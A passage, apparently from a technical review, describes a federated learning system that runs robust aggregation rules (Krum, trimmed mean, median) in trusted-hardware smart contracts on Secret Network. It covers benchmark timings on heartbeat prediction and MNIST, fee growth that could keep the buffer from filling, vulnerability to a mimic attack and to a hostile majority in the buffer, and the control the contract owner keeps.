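Akram and colleagues, at the French research institute EURECOM and partner institutions, used the same kind of hardware through Secret Network, a public blockchain whose nodes run smart contracts inside Intel's trusted execution environment. Clients send encrypted updates to a contract, which decrypts them and collects them in a buffer. When the buffer is full, the contract applies Krum, the trimmed mean or the median and publishes the new model. At least two-thirds of the network's validators must agree on each block.

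The system was tested on predicting irregular heartbeats from the medical records of 2,126 patients, and on MNIST. Three of the 10 clients were hostile in the medical runs, as were five of the 15 in the MNIST runs.

| Task | Rule | Uploading an update | Running the contract | Data per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | Krum | 4.2 s | 0.12 s | 13.67 KB |
| Heartbeats | Trimmed mean | 4.0 s | 0.11 s | 13.67 KB |
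| Heartbeats | Median | 4.1 s | 0.10 s | 13.67 KB |
| MNIST | Krum | 4.2 s | 3.48 s | 19.42 KB |
| MNIST | Trimmed mean | 4.1 s | 2.96 s | 19.42 KB |
| MNIST | Median | 4.1 s | 2.61 s | 19.42 KB |

On MNIST, the trimmed mean ran about 350 times as fast as in SABLE, which shows the advantage of trusted hardware over computing on encrypted data. Akram and colleagues did not test an ordinary server with the same hardware, so their results do not show what overhead or benefit the blockchain itself added.

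The amount of data is small because the models are small and the clients rounded each MNIST parameter to 2 bits. The network's fees would be a problem for larger models. The contract must store every update until the buffer is full, and each upload costs more than the last. If the first costs x, the fifteenth costs 15x, and all fifteen together cost 120x. Secret Network rejects transactions when the fees grow too high, so the buffer might never fill. Rules based on cosines or limits on update size had the same problem, so FLTrust would be difficult to run there.

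The rules also keep their weaknesses when run on this hardware. Trimmed mean performed worst against the mimic attack, in which hostile clients copy one honest participant, although the medical model still reached about 90% accuracy. The buffer adds another weakness because it may be as small as half the number of authorised clients. With ten clients, three attackers who submitted first could supply three of the five updates in the buffer, and none of the three rules can withstand a hostile majority.

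The blockchain still leaves some control with a central operator. The contract's owner decides which clients may take part, pays for each aggregation and can deactivate the contract at any time. Clients no longer need to trust one organisation to calculate the result correctly, but they still depend on the owner to let them participate and on Intel's hardware to keep their updates secret.
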